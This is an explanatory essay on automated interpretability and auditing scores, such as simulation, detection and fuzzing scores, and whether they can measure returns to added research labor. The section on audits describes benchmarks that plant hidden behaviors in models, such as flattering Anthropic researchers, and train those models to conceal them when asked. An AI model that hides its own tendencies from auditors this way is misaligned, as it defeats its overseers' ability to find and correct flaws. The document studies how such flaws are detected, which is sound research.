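# Proxy metrics for automated interpretability and auditing, and whether they can measure returns to added labor

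## What is being graded, and why added labor needs a measure of output

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe what the internal parts of another do. Automated auditing uses AI agents (language models that can run tools and act over many steps) to search a model for behaviors its makers may not know about. Both save human labor. In OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, researchers used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, because inspecting neurons by hand does not scale to networks with billions of parameters. OpenAI described the project as part of a plan to automate alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

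Agents can produce explanations and audit reports far faster than people can check them, so researchers grade the output with automatic scores. Deciding whether to spend more on this research requires estimating how much more knowledge the extra work would bring, and that takes some measure of the knowledge. The automatic scores could serve as that measure, since they already exist and cost little. Whether they are good enough depends first on what they grade.

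### Explanations of features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. A neuron is a single unit of the network that outputs one activation per token. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. Such a neuron outputs a high number at each period and a number near zero elsewhere.

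Most neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text, so a short description of one will be wrong somewhere. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained on the model's activations. It converts the activations at one point in the model into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero at any given token, and then reconstructs the original activations from that list. Each position in the list is an SAE feature, and researchers hope that a feature, unlike most neurons, stands for one thing. For example, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) shows a feature that activates on phrases like "quickly circle back" and "forced to retreat".

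The explanation of that feature is a short text describing what it responds to, which is prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return or a reversal. The explainer, the language model that writes the text, was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. It first read 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked. The scorer is a language model that receives the explanation and a set of passages, without the activations, and predicts where the feature activates. Given this explanation, a scorer should accept a passage about someone turning back and reject a list of frozen pizzas and snacks.

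One of the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues worked with has about 131,000 features, and others have millions. They put the cost of explaining a million features at around $200. No team is going to read a million explanations, let alone check them against the activations, so the grading has to be automatic too. Three scores are in common use:

- The simulation score is the correlation between the activations a scorer predicts from an explanation, token by token, and the real ones.
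- The detection score is how well a scorer, given an explanation, tells passages that activate the feature from passages that do not.
- The fuzzing score is how well a scorer, given an explanation, judges whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.

### Findings about a target model

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of a model's tendencies, such as whether it flatters its users or pursues a goal that it conceals. The model being audited is the target model, and an investigator agent is an AI agent that carries out the audit with a given set of tools. The agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) could chat with the target, analyze training data and use interpretability tools. In one transcript, it used those tools to guess that the target recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess with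 the target. The output of an audit is a finding, which in this case is a written statement of that tendency.

Such a sentence is harder to grade than an explanation of a feature, which implies predictions that anyone with the model can check against its activations. A finding about an ordinary model can't be checked against a known answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for agents that design their own experiments on a model's components. The agents' conclusions are open-ended and can differ considerably between runs, and two equally valid explanations may use different levels of abstraction.

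Researchers can get an answer key by planting a behavior, which means training a flaw into the target model on purpose. For the *AuditBench* benchmark, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors across 56 models. One behavior is to give only enthusiastic feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. They also trained the models not to confess when asked, because a model that readily admits its flaw is unrealistically easy to audit.

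An auditing game is a test in which investigators try to find a planted behavior without knowing what it is. The recovery rate is the share of audits in which they name the behavior correctly. Anthropic acknowledges that these artificial behaviors may not resemble the problems that real models have.

### From labor to research value

Explanations and audit findings both sit in the middle of the same chain:

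labor → output → score → research value

Labor is the hours that people or agents put in, and output is what they write down. A grading procedure gives the output a score. Research value is the true and usable knowledge about models that the output is meant to provide, including knowledge of problems nobody planted. No procedure converts a score into research value, so people infer the value from the score.

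A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of one they cannot measure directly. Economists who study innovation have long relied on proxies, and patents are a common one for research output. But Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that a change in patent law can affect the number of patents even if the research stays the same.

An explanation's score can likewise misrepresent its value. OpenAI observes that a neuron that activates on periods might be signaling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. The explanation "activates on periods" predicts the activations equally well in both cases, so it should get the same high score in both, even though what the neuron does for the model remains unknown. A score can also be too low. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a model produce words related to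 reputation. This effect is easy to state, but the text that activates the feature has no simple description, so a score based on predicting activations understates how well the feature can be explained.

Measurement theory, a framework from the social sciences, distinguishes a score's reliability from its validity. A score is reliable if it stays the same when arbitrary details of the measurement change, such as which passages were drawn for the scorer. It is valid if it measures what people use it to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) describes random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

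They also treat validity as a matter of degree that depends on context. In an audit, for example, recovery rate could be a valid measure of skill at finding planted behaviors but a poor measure of skill at finding natural ones. Of the kinds of validity they list, predictive validity is the most relevant to research value, which is whether scores predict other observable things that they ought to predict.

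Reliability should be tested first. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) study only the reliability of explanation scores, arguing that it is a precondition for any claim of validity. That seems right, because a score that depends mostly on chance cannot track how well anyone understands the feature. But a perfectly stable score can still measure the wrong thing, and cheap labor makes this worse. Averaging over many runs reduces random error but not systematic error, so a very large experiment can produce a precise estimate of an irrelevant quantity.

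### Labor elasticity

Economists express how much more output extra labor brings as an elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in an input, with the other inputs held fixed. For labor elasticity, the input is research labor and the output is research output.

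Suppose a lab doubles the hours its agents spend on audits and gets 20 percent more output. The elasticity is roughly the percentage change in output divided by the percentage change in labor, which here is 20/100, or 0.2. (For changes this large, economists usually compare logarithms, which gives about 0.26.) An elasticity of 1 would mean that doubling the hours doubled the output, and 0 would mean that the extra hours produced no additional output.

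Holding other inputs fixed takes some care with agents, because an agent's labor is itself computation. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish inference compute, which runs the AI models, from experimental compute, which runs the experiments. If a lab doubles both its agents' hours and their experimental compute, it measures the combined return, which may be much higher than the return to labor alone.

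Labor elasticity describes how progress responds to more research effort at a given moment. Erdil and colleagues distinguish this from the tendency of new ideas to become harder (or easier) to find as old ones accumulate. Even at a given moment, doubling the effort often brings less than double the progress, because research is hard to split among people working at the same time. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

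Measuring any of this for human research is notoriously difficult. Erdil and colleagues warn that the right measures of both input and output may be unknown. They quote the economist Nicholas Bloom and coauthors, who wanted to use the falling price of light as a case but gave up because research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and they did not know how to add it up.

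An experimenter also cannot simply add human researchers and observe the results. For audits, Anthropic explains that a person who has learned the answer to an auditing game cannot play it again, that auditors differ in skill, and that recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results is close to impossible.

Agents remove most of these obstacles on the input side. An experimenter can start any number of copies from the same state, give each the same task and log the hours. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their investigator agent 16 times on each of 56 target models with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits. Agent hours are also cheap. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), ran nine agents on an alignment problem for a total of 800 hours and paid about $22 an hour, including computing for experiments. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in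 *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), put the cost of an agent hour at roughly $4 in model charges alone, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At these prices, a team can run the same task for 10, 100 and 1,000 hours and plot the results.

The plot would show the elasticity of agent labor, which may not apply to human labor. Anthropic reports that its agents sometimes struggle where a human would not, for instance in keeping track of a long investigation. Measuring output also remains as hard as before, and exact counts of agent hours do not help if the score is a poor proxy for output.

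### Short of labor, or of something else

The size of the elasticity bears on a disagreement about what alignment research lacks. Wen and colleagues write that human researchers are the bottleneck because there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If they are right, and if agents can do the work, output should respond strongly to added hours, and $22 an hour is cheap. They expect that once agents can propose and carry out ideas, the bottleneck will be good evaluations, meaning metrics that agents can optimize without merely learning the quirks of the test.

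*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, argues that the main obstacles to alignment research are structural and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It rejects the hope that alignment research will speed up as AI systems become more capable, so that most of the work could happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If the paper is right, adding more agents, or more capable ones, would help little until the institutions were in place.

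An elasticity near zero would fit that view, but it would fit others equally well. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a shortage of any one input can limit what the rest contribute when the inputs complement each other. The elasticity would also be low if agents were waiting for experimental compute, or if nobody had time to verify their findings. Finding out which input is scarce requires varying the inputs other than labor one at a time. Without that step, a funder might buy computing power for an agenda that needed better evaluations.

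The score can also mislead about whether an agenda needs more labor. If it rises with the volume of work, the agenda will seem to need more labor even when the extra hours add nothing of value. The agenda will seem to have all the labor it can use if the score has stopped responding to real improvements.

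## Simulation scores: predicting activations from an explanation

The simulation score is the oldest of the three explanation scores. OpenAI introduced it in May 2023 together with its explanations of GPT-2's neurons, reasoning that anyone who understands what a neuron responds to should be able to predict its activations on new text.

### The procedure

OpenAI went through the same steps for every neuron:

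1. Researchers ran a large body of text through GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded the neuron's activation at each token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, put the amount at 60,000 random passages of 64 tokens each.
2. They picked the five passages with the neuron's highest activations, set negative activations to zero and converted the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
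3. The explainer, GPT-4, read these passages as a list of tokens with the activation beside each one, and wrote a short explanation.
4. The scorer, also GPT-4, read the explanation and a set of other passages without their activations. For each token it predicted an activation from 0 to 10.
5. A program computed the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, pooling the tokens of all the passages.

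Researchers often call this kind of scorer a simulator because it imitates the neuron. Its prediction for a token is an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability that the language model assigns to each number. OpenAI's public service did not provide those probabilities for GPT-4, so Lee and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 as their scorer, as did Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. As a result, the earliest scores from different teams came from different scorers.

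The correlation is Pearson's r. Let aᵢ be the real activation at token i and pᵢ the predicted one, with means ā and p̄. Then

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

The numerator is large when the predictions and the activations are above their means at the same tokens. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1.

Suppose a passage has five tokens, and the scorer makes one set of predictions from a sharp explanation and another from a vague one:

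| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Prediction from the sharp explanation | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Prediction from the vague explanation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Subtracting the means gives −2, −2, 6, −2, 0 for the real activations and −2, −1, 7, −2, −2 for the sharp explanation. The products of these pairs sum to 4 + 2 + 42 + 4 + 0 = 52. The squares sum to 48 for the real activations and 62 for the sharp explanation, so r = 52/√(48 × 62), or about 0.95. For the vague explanation, subtracting the mean gives 1, 1, 1, −4, 1. The products with the real activations' values sum to 10 and the squares to 20, so r = 10/√(48 × 20), or about 0.32.

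The sharp explanation scores 0.95 even though the scorer missed the weak activation at token 5, because the strong activation at token 3 dominates the sums. The vague explanation scores 0.32 mostly because it rules out a single token. Pearson's r also ignores scale, so predictions ten times too small would get the same score.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues report scores for some SAE features. The explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and one about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means the predictions tended to be high where the activations were low.

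### Top-and-random sampling

The score depends heavily on which passages the scorer receives. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two versions of OpenAI's test. One uses five random passages, and the other, called top-and-random, adds five passages on which the neuron activates most strongly.

Ten random passages contain only 640 tokens, and most features activate rarely. As Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues point out, a random sample of that size will probably contain no strong activations of any but the most common features, which leaves the scorer with almost nothing to predict. Including the top passages solves this, though random passages alone would be the fairer test if there were enough of them. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give another reason to include the top passages. A neuron that responds to many unrelated things may have no simple explanation,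 and a test weighted toward its strongest activations shows how the method might perform if that were not a problem. The random passages penalize an explanation so broad that it predicts activity everywhere.

The drawback is that the mix can raise an explanation's score when the scorer correctly predicts which passages are active but not which tokens are. Suppose the worked example also includes a random five-token passage on which the neuron stays at 0, and the scorer correctly predicts 0 for every token in it from either explanation. The sharp explanation's score rises only from 0.95 to 0.96. The vague explanation's score rises from 0.32 to 0.51, although its predictions for the original passage are no better than before.

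*Explainer—AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, a summary of early work on SAE features, describes activations that stayed high across a whole passage. GPT-4's explanations were enough to distinguish these passages from random ones, but not to explain the variation within them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues found that scores on random passages alone were much lower, though their SAE features still beat the alternatives. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) constructed a rule that outscores GPT-4's published simulator without using the explanation.

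### What raised the scores in 2023

Most of OpenAI's explanations scored poorly, with an average of about 0.15. Scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger models. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI found most of these neurons not very interesting.

Human-written explanations were not much better than GPT-4's. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's were worse, while Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues describe them as very close to average human quality, given similar data. Both can be true if the gap was small, and a small gap would suggest that the low scores were due more to the neurons than to the explainer.

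OpenAI nevertheless found several ways to raise the scores. More capable explainers helped, though Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow. Lee and colleagues measured a similar gain on random neurons, where GPT-3.5 scored 0.096 with OpenAI's original prompt and GPT-4 scored 0.121. They then matched that gain much more cheaply by rewriting the prompt to show ordinary text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens. This raised GPT-3.5's score to 0.125 and cut the prompt's length by more than half. The new format made no significant difference with GPT-4 as the explainer, so the measured return to a better explainer depends on the prompt format.

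Lee and colleagues also had five of the paper's authors rate explanations of neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, without knowing which prompt had produced each explanation. With the original prompt, GPT-3.5's explanations averaged 3.5 out of 5 and GPT-4's averaged 4.4. Yet the simulation scores for neurons of this kind were 0.242 for GPT-3.5 and 0.228 for GPT-4. This comparison is loose, since the samples of neurons differed and the raters judged the two explainers separately. Still, the explanations seem to have gotten noticeably better while the simulation score did not improve. In OpenAI's own check, however, people preferred explanations with higher scores.

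Revising explanations also raised the scores. OpenAI asked GPT-4 to suggest counterexamples, then to revise the explanation using the neuron's activations on them. Of all the gains, this one most resembles a return to research labor, because the extra work collects new evidence about the neuron. But the score may not reflect all of that work. The research group EleutherAI points out that if a feature activates on "stop" only in phrases like "don't stop", a simulator could mark "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation. A counterexample such as "stop the car" would expose the mistake, but correcting it would barely raise the score if the test passages rarely contained "stop" outside those phrases.

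Scores rose most when the explanations described directions instead of single neurons. A direction's activation is a weighted sum of neuron activations. OpenAI started with a random direction in layer 10, generated an explanation, and had the simulator predict activations from it. It then held those predictions fixed and adjusted the weights so that the direction's real activations correlated better with them. After many rounds of this, the directions' top-and-random scores averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons, and that average was higher than the scores of about 98.5 percent of the neurons.

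OpenAI's effort raised the score by finding directions that were easy to explain. GPT-4 did not get better at explaining neurons, and nobody learned more about the neurons in layer 10. The directions could still be worth knowing about if the model uses them, but the correlation does not test for that. An agent that can choose what it explains could raise its average score in the same way without understanding more of the model. OpenAI also raised scores by training models with different activation functions (the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output), which again changes what is being explained.

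### Sampling many explanations and keeping the best

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the interpretability company Transluce, has the clearest measurement of how simulation scores respond to effort. The paper explains all 458,752 neurons of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

The researchers' main technique was best-of-k sampling. The explainer writes k explanations, a simulator scores each one, and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. In five attempts to explain one neuron, vague explanations about technical terms and official documents scored below 0.1, and one about capital letters such as "A" and "B" scored 0.28. An explanation about word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored highest, at 0.86.

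Choi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to output the activations directly, because scoring so many candidates with a large prompted model would have been slow. The whole project cost about $0.046 per neuron.

The average score of the best explanation from k attempts rose quickly with the first few extra attempts and much more slowly after that, following a power law that leveled off toward a ceiling. A curve fitted to the results for up to 25 attempts correctly predicted the results for 26 to 50. Training the explainer on the winning explanations shifted the curve upward. The original explainer would have needed about 150 attempts to match the trained one's score with 50.

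So the return to additional attempts was predictable and fell quickly, but it was specific to the explainer. It was also measured by the same score used to choose the explanations. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favors explanations that scored well by chance, so Choi and colleagues rescored the chosen explanations on fresh passages. For a sample of 100 neurons, the scores were only 0.04 lower on average. However, this check used the same simulator. If the chosen explanations had scored well partly because their wording suited that simulator, they would have kept that advantage on any set of passages.

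Choi and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that a fine-tuned simulator may learn patterns that mean nothing to people. They therefore compared their explanations with those of a human expert under two scorers. The expert wrote roughly three drafts per neuron, could see the score of each, and spent an average of 3.6 minutes on a neuron.

| Scorer | Automated explanations | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
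| Fine-tuned simulator (8 billion parameters) | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Prompted simulator (70 billion parameters) | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The automated explanations scored higher than the expert's both times, although they were the best of 25 attempts and the expert's were the best of about three. Scores depended far more on the choice of scorer than on who wrote the explanations. The same automated explanations scored 0.23 lower when the scorer changed. The rise from 0.15 in 2023 to 0.61 in 2024 therefore does not show a fourfold improvement in explanations, because the scorer, the model and the mix of test passages had all changed. The 2024 mix contained 20 top passages for every five random ones.

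### Simulation in 2026

Researchers still use the simulation score, but it is now one option among several. *NeuronScope* (2026), a multi-agent system for explaining neurons, defines its score as the Pearson correlation between simulated and true activations. *LINE* (2026) applies the same test to vision models, with an image-text model as the simulator. Van der Ben and colleagues include simulation as one of four scores and have Google's Gemini Flash write its predictions as numbers from 0 to 10. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, still offers a version of OpenAI's explanation prompt adapted to newer models, but Chen notes that the scoring runs it stores are fuzzing runs.

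Chen also repeated part of the 2023 experiment with a new scorer. On 400 neurons from OpenAI's data, GPT-4's original predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. Jev, a commercial model from 2026, reached 0.197 with the same explanations and passages. An open model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.125. Jev's lead disappeared when Chen compared only the rank order of the activations, so it may not reflect a better reading of the explanations.

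The average thus rose by almost a quarter even though no explanation had changed. In an experiment on returns to labor, replacing the scorer halfway through could produce a gain of that size, which would look like a result of the extra hours. The scorer has to stay the same for the whole experiment, even after better ones become available.

### What a perfect score would leave out

OpenAI listed the score's main limits. Its explanations describe a neuron only as a function of the input text. They don't cover the mechanism that makes the neuron activate or what its activation does later in the model. Because they describe a correlation, even high-scoring explanations could fail badly on text unlike the test passages. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found that such failures were common. When they treated GPT-4's explanations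 as predictions about when a neuron activates, even those for the best-scoring 0.6 percent of neurons were far from faithful.

OpenAI did have a test that involved the model's output, which it called ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's predictions of the next token change. It then compares this with the change that results from fixing the neuron at its average activation:

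ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation)

A score of 1 means that the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 means that they do no better than the average activation. The test was too demanding to run routinely, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation, which it had found to be a reasonable proxy for the ablation score.

Ablation scoring tests whether the simulator's errors affect the model's output, not whether the explanation identifies what the model uses the neuron for. If "activates on periods" lets the simulator predict the period neuron's activations perfectly, then substituting the predictions leaves the output unchanged, whatever the neuron does for the model.

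## Detection and fuzzing scores: sorting examples with an explanation

A simulation score requires a predicted number for every token, which is expensive for an SAE with millions of features. In 2024 EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 with earlier methods would cost about $200,000. Paulo and colleagues later estimated the cost of scoring alone, for 100,000 features with 100 passages each. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the scorer, simulation costs about $3,600 if the scorer can predict all the activations in one pass. That requires the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in its prompt, which providers of the best closed models don't release. Predicting one token at a time raises the cost to $18,700 with Llama, or $219,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

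They instead have the scorer answer yes-or-no questions. Detection costs $588 and fuzzing $676 for the same number of features and passages. At these rates, scoring a million explanations by detection would still cost nearly $6,000, while writing them costs about $200.

Paulo and colleagues also argue that a yes-or-no question suits SAE features better. Any given feature activates on fewer than 0.01 percent of passages. Someone who knew only when the feature was active, and guessed its average strength each time, would capture most of the variation. They conclude that a good explanation should work as a classifier, separating the passages that activate a feature from those that do not.

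### What the scorer sees

Both tests use recorded activations. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model and recorded where each feature activated. To compare explanation methods, they then drew 100 activating passages and 100 randomly chosen non-activating ones for each of about 500 features. They sorted the activating passages into ten groups by activation strength and took ten from each, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones.

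In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and five shuffled passages with nothing marked in them. It answers 1 for each passage that fits the explanation and 0 for the others, and it does not have to identify the word that activates the feature. One demonstration in the prompt uses an explanation about positions in American football, specifically the tight end. The right answer is 1 for a passage about a Patriots tight end and 0 for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

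In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer should judge a passage correct only if every marked token fits the explanation. With the football explanation, marking "tight end" is correct, but marking "about" and "men" is wrong, even in a passage about football coaches.

Teams create the wrongly marked passages in different ways. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system for diagnosing failed explanations, marks random inactive tokens in passages that activate the feature. In the fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, according to Chen, the false marks are in passages that do not activate the feature. This makes the test easier, since the topic of the passage can reveal the answer. Chen found that the position of the marks can also reveal it.

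### From answers to a score

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. It misleads when the two groups differ in size. Neuronpedia's stored runs have 20 activating passages and 5 non-activating ones, so a scorer that always answered yes would be right 80 percent of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positives accepted + share of negatives rejected)

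A scorer that always answers yes gets a balanced accuracy of ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, the same as guessing. When the groups are equal in size, as in Paulo and colleagues' tests, accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

Van der Ben and colleagues report the AUC (area under the curve), which can take the scorer's confidence into account. The AUC is the probability that a random positive example receives higher confidence than a random negative one, counting ties as half. If three positives receive 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two negatives receive 0.6 and 0.1, the positive is higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the scorer gives only yes-or-no answers, the AUC equals balanced accuracy.

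On all these scales, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, so a score of 0.75 is halfway between the two. Paulo and colleagues' explanations had median scores of 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Random explanations scored 0.51 on both.

### Easy and hard negatives

A detection score depends heavily on the choice of negatives. Suppose a feature activates only on years, but its explanation is "numbers". A scorer that follows the explanation accepts every passage containing a number. It gets all the positives right, since years are numbers, and errs only on negatives that contain other numbers, such as prices.

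| Negatives containing other numbers | Positives accepted | Negatives rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 100 percent | 98 percent | 0.99 |
| 50 percent | 100 percent | 50 percent | 0.75 |

The correct explanation, "years", would score 1 either way. An explainer that found the correction would gain 0.25 with the hard negatives and 0.01 with the easy ones. With easy negatives it might gain nothing, because a random draw of 100 has a 13 percent chance of including no numbers other than years.

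A score of 0.99 also doesn't mean that "numbers" predicts the feature well in ordinary text. Suppose one passage in a thousand activates the feature. Among 100,000 passages, 100 would activate it and about 2,000 others would contain numbers but not activate it. The scorer would accept all of these, but fewer than 5 percent of them would activate the feature.

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which is worse in larger SAEs because their features are narrower. They suggest using similar features, meaning those with nearly the same direction inside the model, to find harder negatives, and cite tests in which a significant fraction of explanations failed to distinguish such features. Harder negatives would make the score more sensitive to good explanations. But the proportion of hard negatives would be another arbitrary choice, and scores based on different proportions would not be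 comparable.

The choice of positives also affects the scores. For a feature that activates on "buffer" and similar words, an explanation written from the strongest activations described things that separate or protect, and scored 0.74 on detection. One written from the full range of activations also covered "buff" and "Buffy" and scored 0.93. For a feature about food, the explanation from the strongest activations scored higher, 0.89 against 0.54. Explanations written from the full range scored higher on average, an advantage that Paulo and colleagues would have missed if they had tested only on the strongest activations.

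### Surprisal, embedding and intervention

Paulo and colleagues introduced three other scores. Surprisal scoring measures how much more probability a language model assigns to a passage when it follows the explanation than when it follows a filler description ("Various unrelated sentences"). The score is the AUC for separating activating passages from the rest using this difference. Embedding scoring converts the explanation and the passages into vectors and uses their similarity in the same way. It costs about $50 per 100,000 features.

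Intervention scoring tests explanations of what a feature does to the model's output. Researchers change the feature's activation while the model writes, and a scorer reads the result. The score measures how much more probable the explanation becomes once the scorer has seen the altered text:

S = average of log p(explanation | altered text) − average of log p(explanation | ordinary text)

A strong enough intervention can make the model produce nearly the same output every time, which is trivial to explain. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's next-token probabilities.

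In Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. Many features, such as one for words related to reputation, were hard to explain from the text that activates them but easy to explain from their effects.

### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues computed the five passage-based scores for the same 800 explanations of Gemma 2 9B features. In a separate comparison, people rated 81 explanations against a total of 700 passages, on a scale from 1 (unrelated to the text) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). The correlations below are rank correlations, and the costs assume the cheaper Llama scorer where a score needs one.

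| Score | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | – | 0.60 | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 | $676 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 | $588 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 | $50 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 | not given |

Fuzzing scores track simulation scores most closely because both depend on finding the right tokens. A feature is inactive at almost every token, so a simulation score mostly reflects whether the scorer located the few active ones. Fuzzing is easier because the candidate tokens are already marked. An explanation about web addresses containing query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The simulator had to predict which parts of an address activate the feature, while the fuzzing scorer mostly had to tell marked links from other marked text.

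A high fuzzing score with a low detection score usually means that the explanation identifies the right kind of word but not the context in which that word activates the feature. For example, an explanation that described verbs linking a subject to additional information scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is below chance. The scorer recognized "is needed" as a match when it was marked. Without marks, it rejected passages that activate the feature and accepted others that do not. Linking verbs are so common that finding one in a passage is weak evidence that the passage activates this feature.

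Fuzzing scores also correlated most strongly with human ratings, but their lead over detection scores could be due to chance. With 81 explanations, a correlation of 0.69 has a margin of error of roughly 0.12. The rating scale also refers to token activation, which makes the human task more like fuzzing than detection. The raters judged whether explanations fit passages, and no one tested whether the explanations helped them understand the model.

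### Small differences read as progress

Researchers often use these scores to compare methods of finding features. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs with transcoders in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. Like an SAE, a transcoder produces a long list of mostly inactive features, but it learns to predict a model component's output from its input, while an SAE reconstructs the activations it is given. They also tested skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output.

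On a small model, Pythia 160M, the average fuzzing score rose from 74.6 percent for the SAE to 86.4 percent for the skip transcoder, and the detection score rose from 70.2 to 80.9 percent. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, both gains were about 4 points. Simulation scores also rose, and the skip transcoders disrupted the models' predictions less when substituted into the models. These measures agree, which makes the result more convincing than any one score would. However, as with OpenAI's adjusted directions, the gain came from changing what was explained rather than from better work on the explanations.

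Smaller differences are harder to interpret. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) trained one SAE for several neighboring layers to save computation. It scored 64 features per SAE and concluded that interpretability differed only marginally from that of separate SAEs. If its scores varied as much between features as Paulo and colleagues' detection scores did, the difference between two SAEs would have a margin of error of nearly 0.06. The paper averaged over layers, which reduces this margin, but it could still have missed a real difference of 0.01 or 0.02.

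*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used suite of SAE tests, includes an automated interpretability score that works like detection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the score as the share of passages for which the scorer correctly predicts whether the feature activates. Chanin (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026) ran this test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The average score was 0.839, and the scores from two single runs would have to differ by about 0.016 to indicate a real difference.

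That is fairly precise, but the score still could not distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. Score differences between training runs, and between snapshots of the same run, were larger than those between variants. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that choices such as the text corpus and the sample of passages affected scores more than the SAE design did.

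Changes to the explainer also had little effect in Paulo and colleagues' tests. Showing it more examples raised scores slightly and then stopped helping, and having it reason step by step made no significant difference. Explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as those by Llama 3.1 70B, and both scored similarly to a human's. If read as returns to effort, these results suggest that extra work on explanations improves them little, perhaps because the features themselves limit how well they can be explained. But the negative examples were chosen at random, so the scores may also have barely reflected improvements such as narrowing "numbers" to "years".

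### Attempts at repair

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proposed a score called purity, which measures whether strong activations occur only with the concept in the explanation. A language model rates ordinary passages 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly they express the concept, and the researchers discard the ambiguous 1s. They rank the remaining passages by the feature's real activation, from highest to lowest, and compute the average precision. For each passage that expresses the concept, they calculate the share of passages ranked at or above it, including itself, that express the concept, and they average those shares. If the first and third of three passages express the concept, purity is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83.

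Low purity can mean that a feature responds to something the explanation leaves out. Puri and colleagues applied the test to a sample of Choi and colleagues' neuron explanations, which had been selected for high simulation scores. Many had low purity, and the 10% with the highest simulation scores had lower purity than the whole sample, so optimizing for simulation score had not improved purity.

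Purity is less useful for detecting explanations that are too broad. In the example of numbers and years, with as many activating as non-activating passages, purity would be 0.99 with the easy negatives and still 0.92 with the hard ones. Van der Ben and colleagues, who adopted purity as their fourth score, also found it very sensitive to which passages were sampled.

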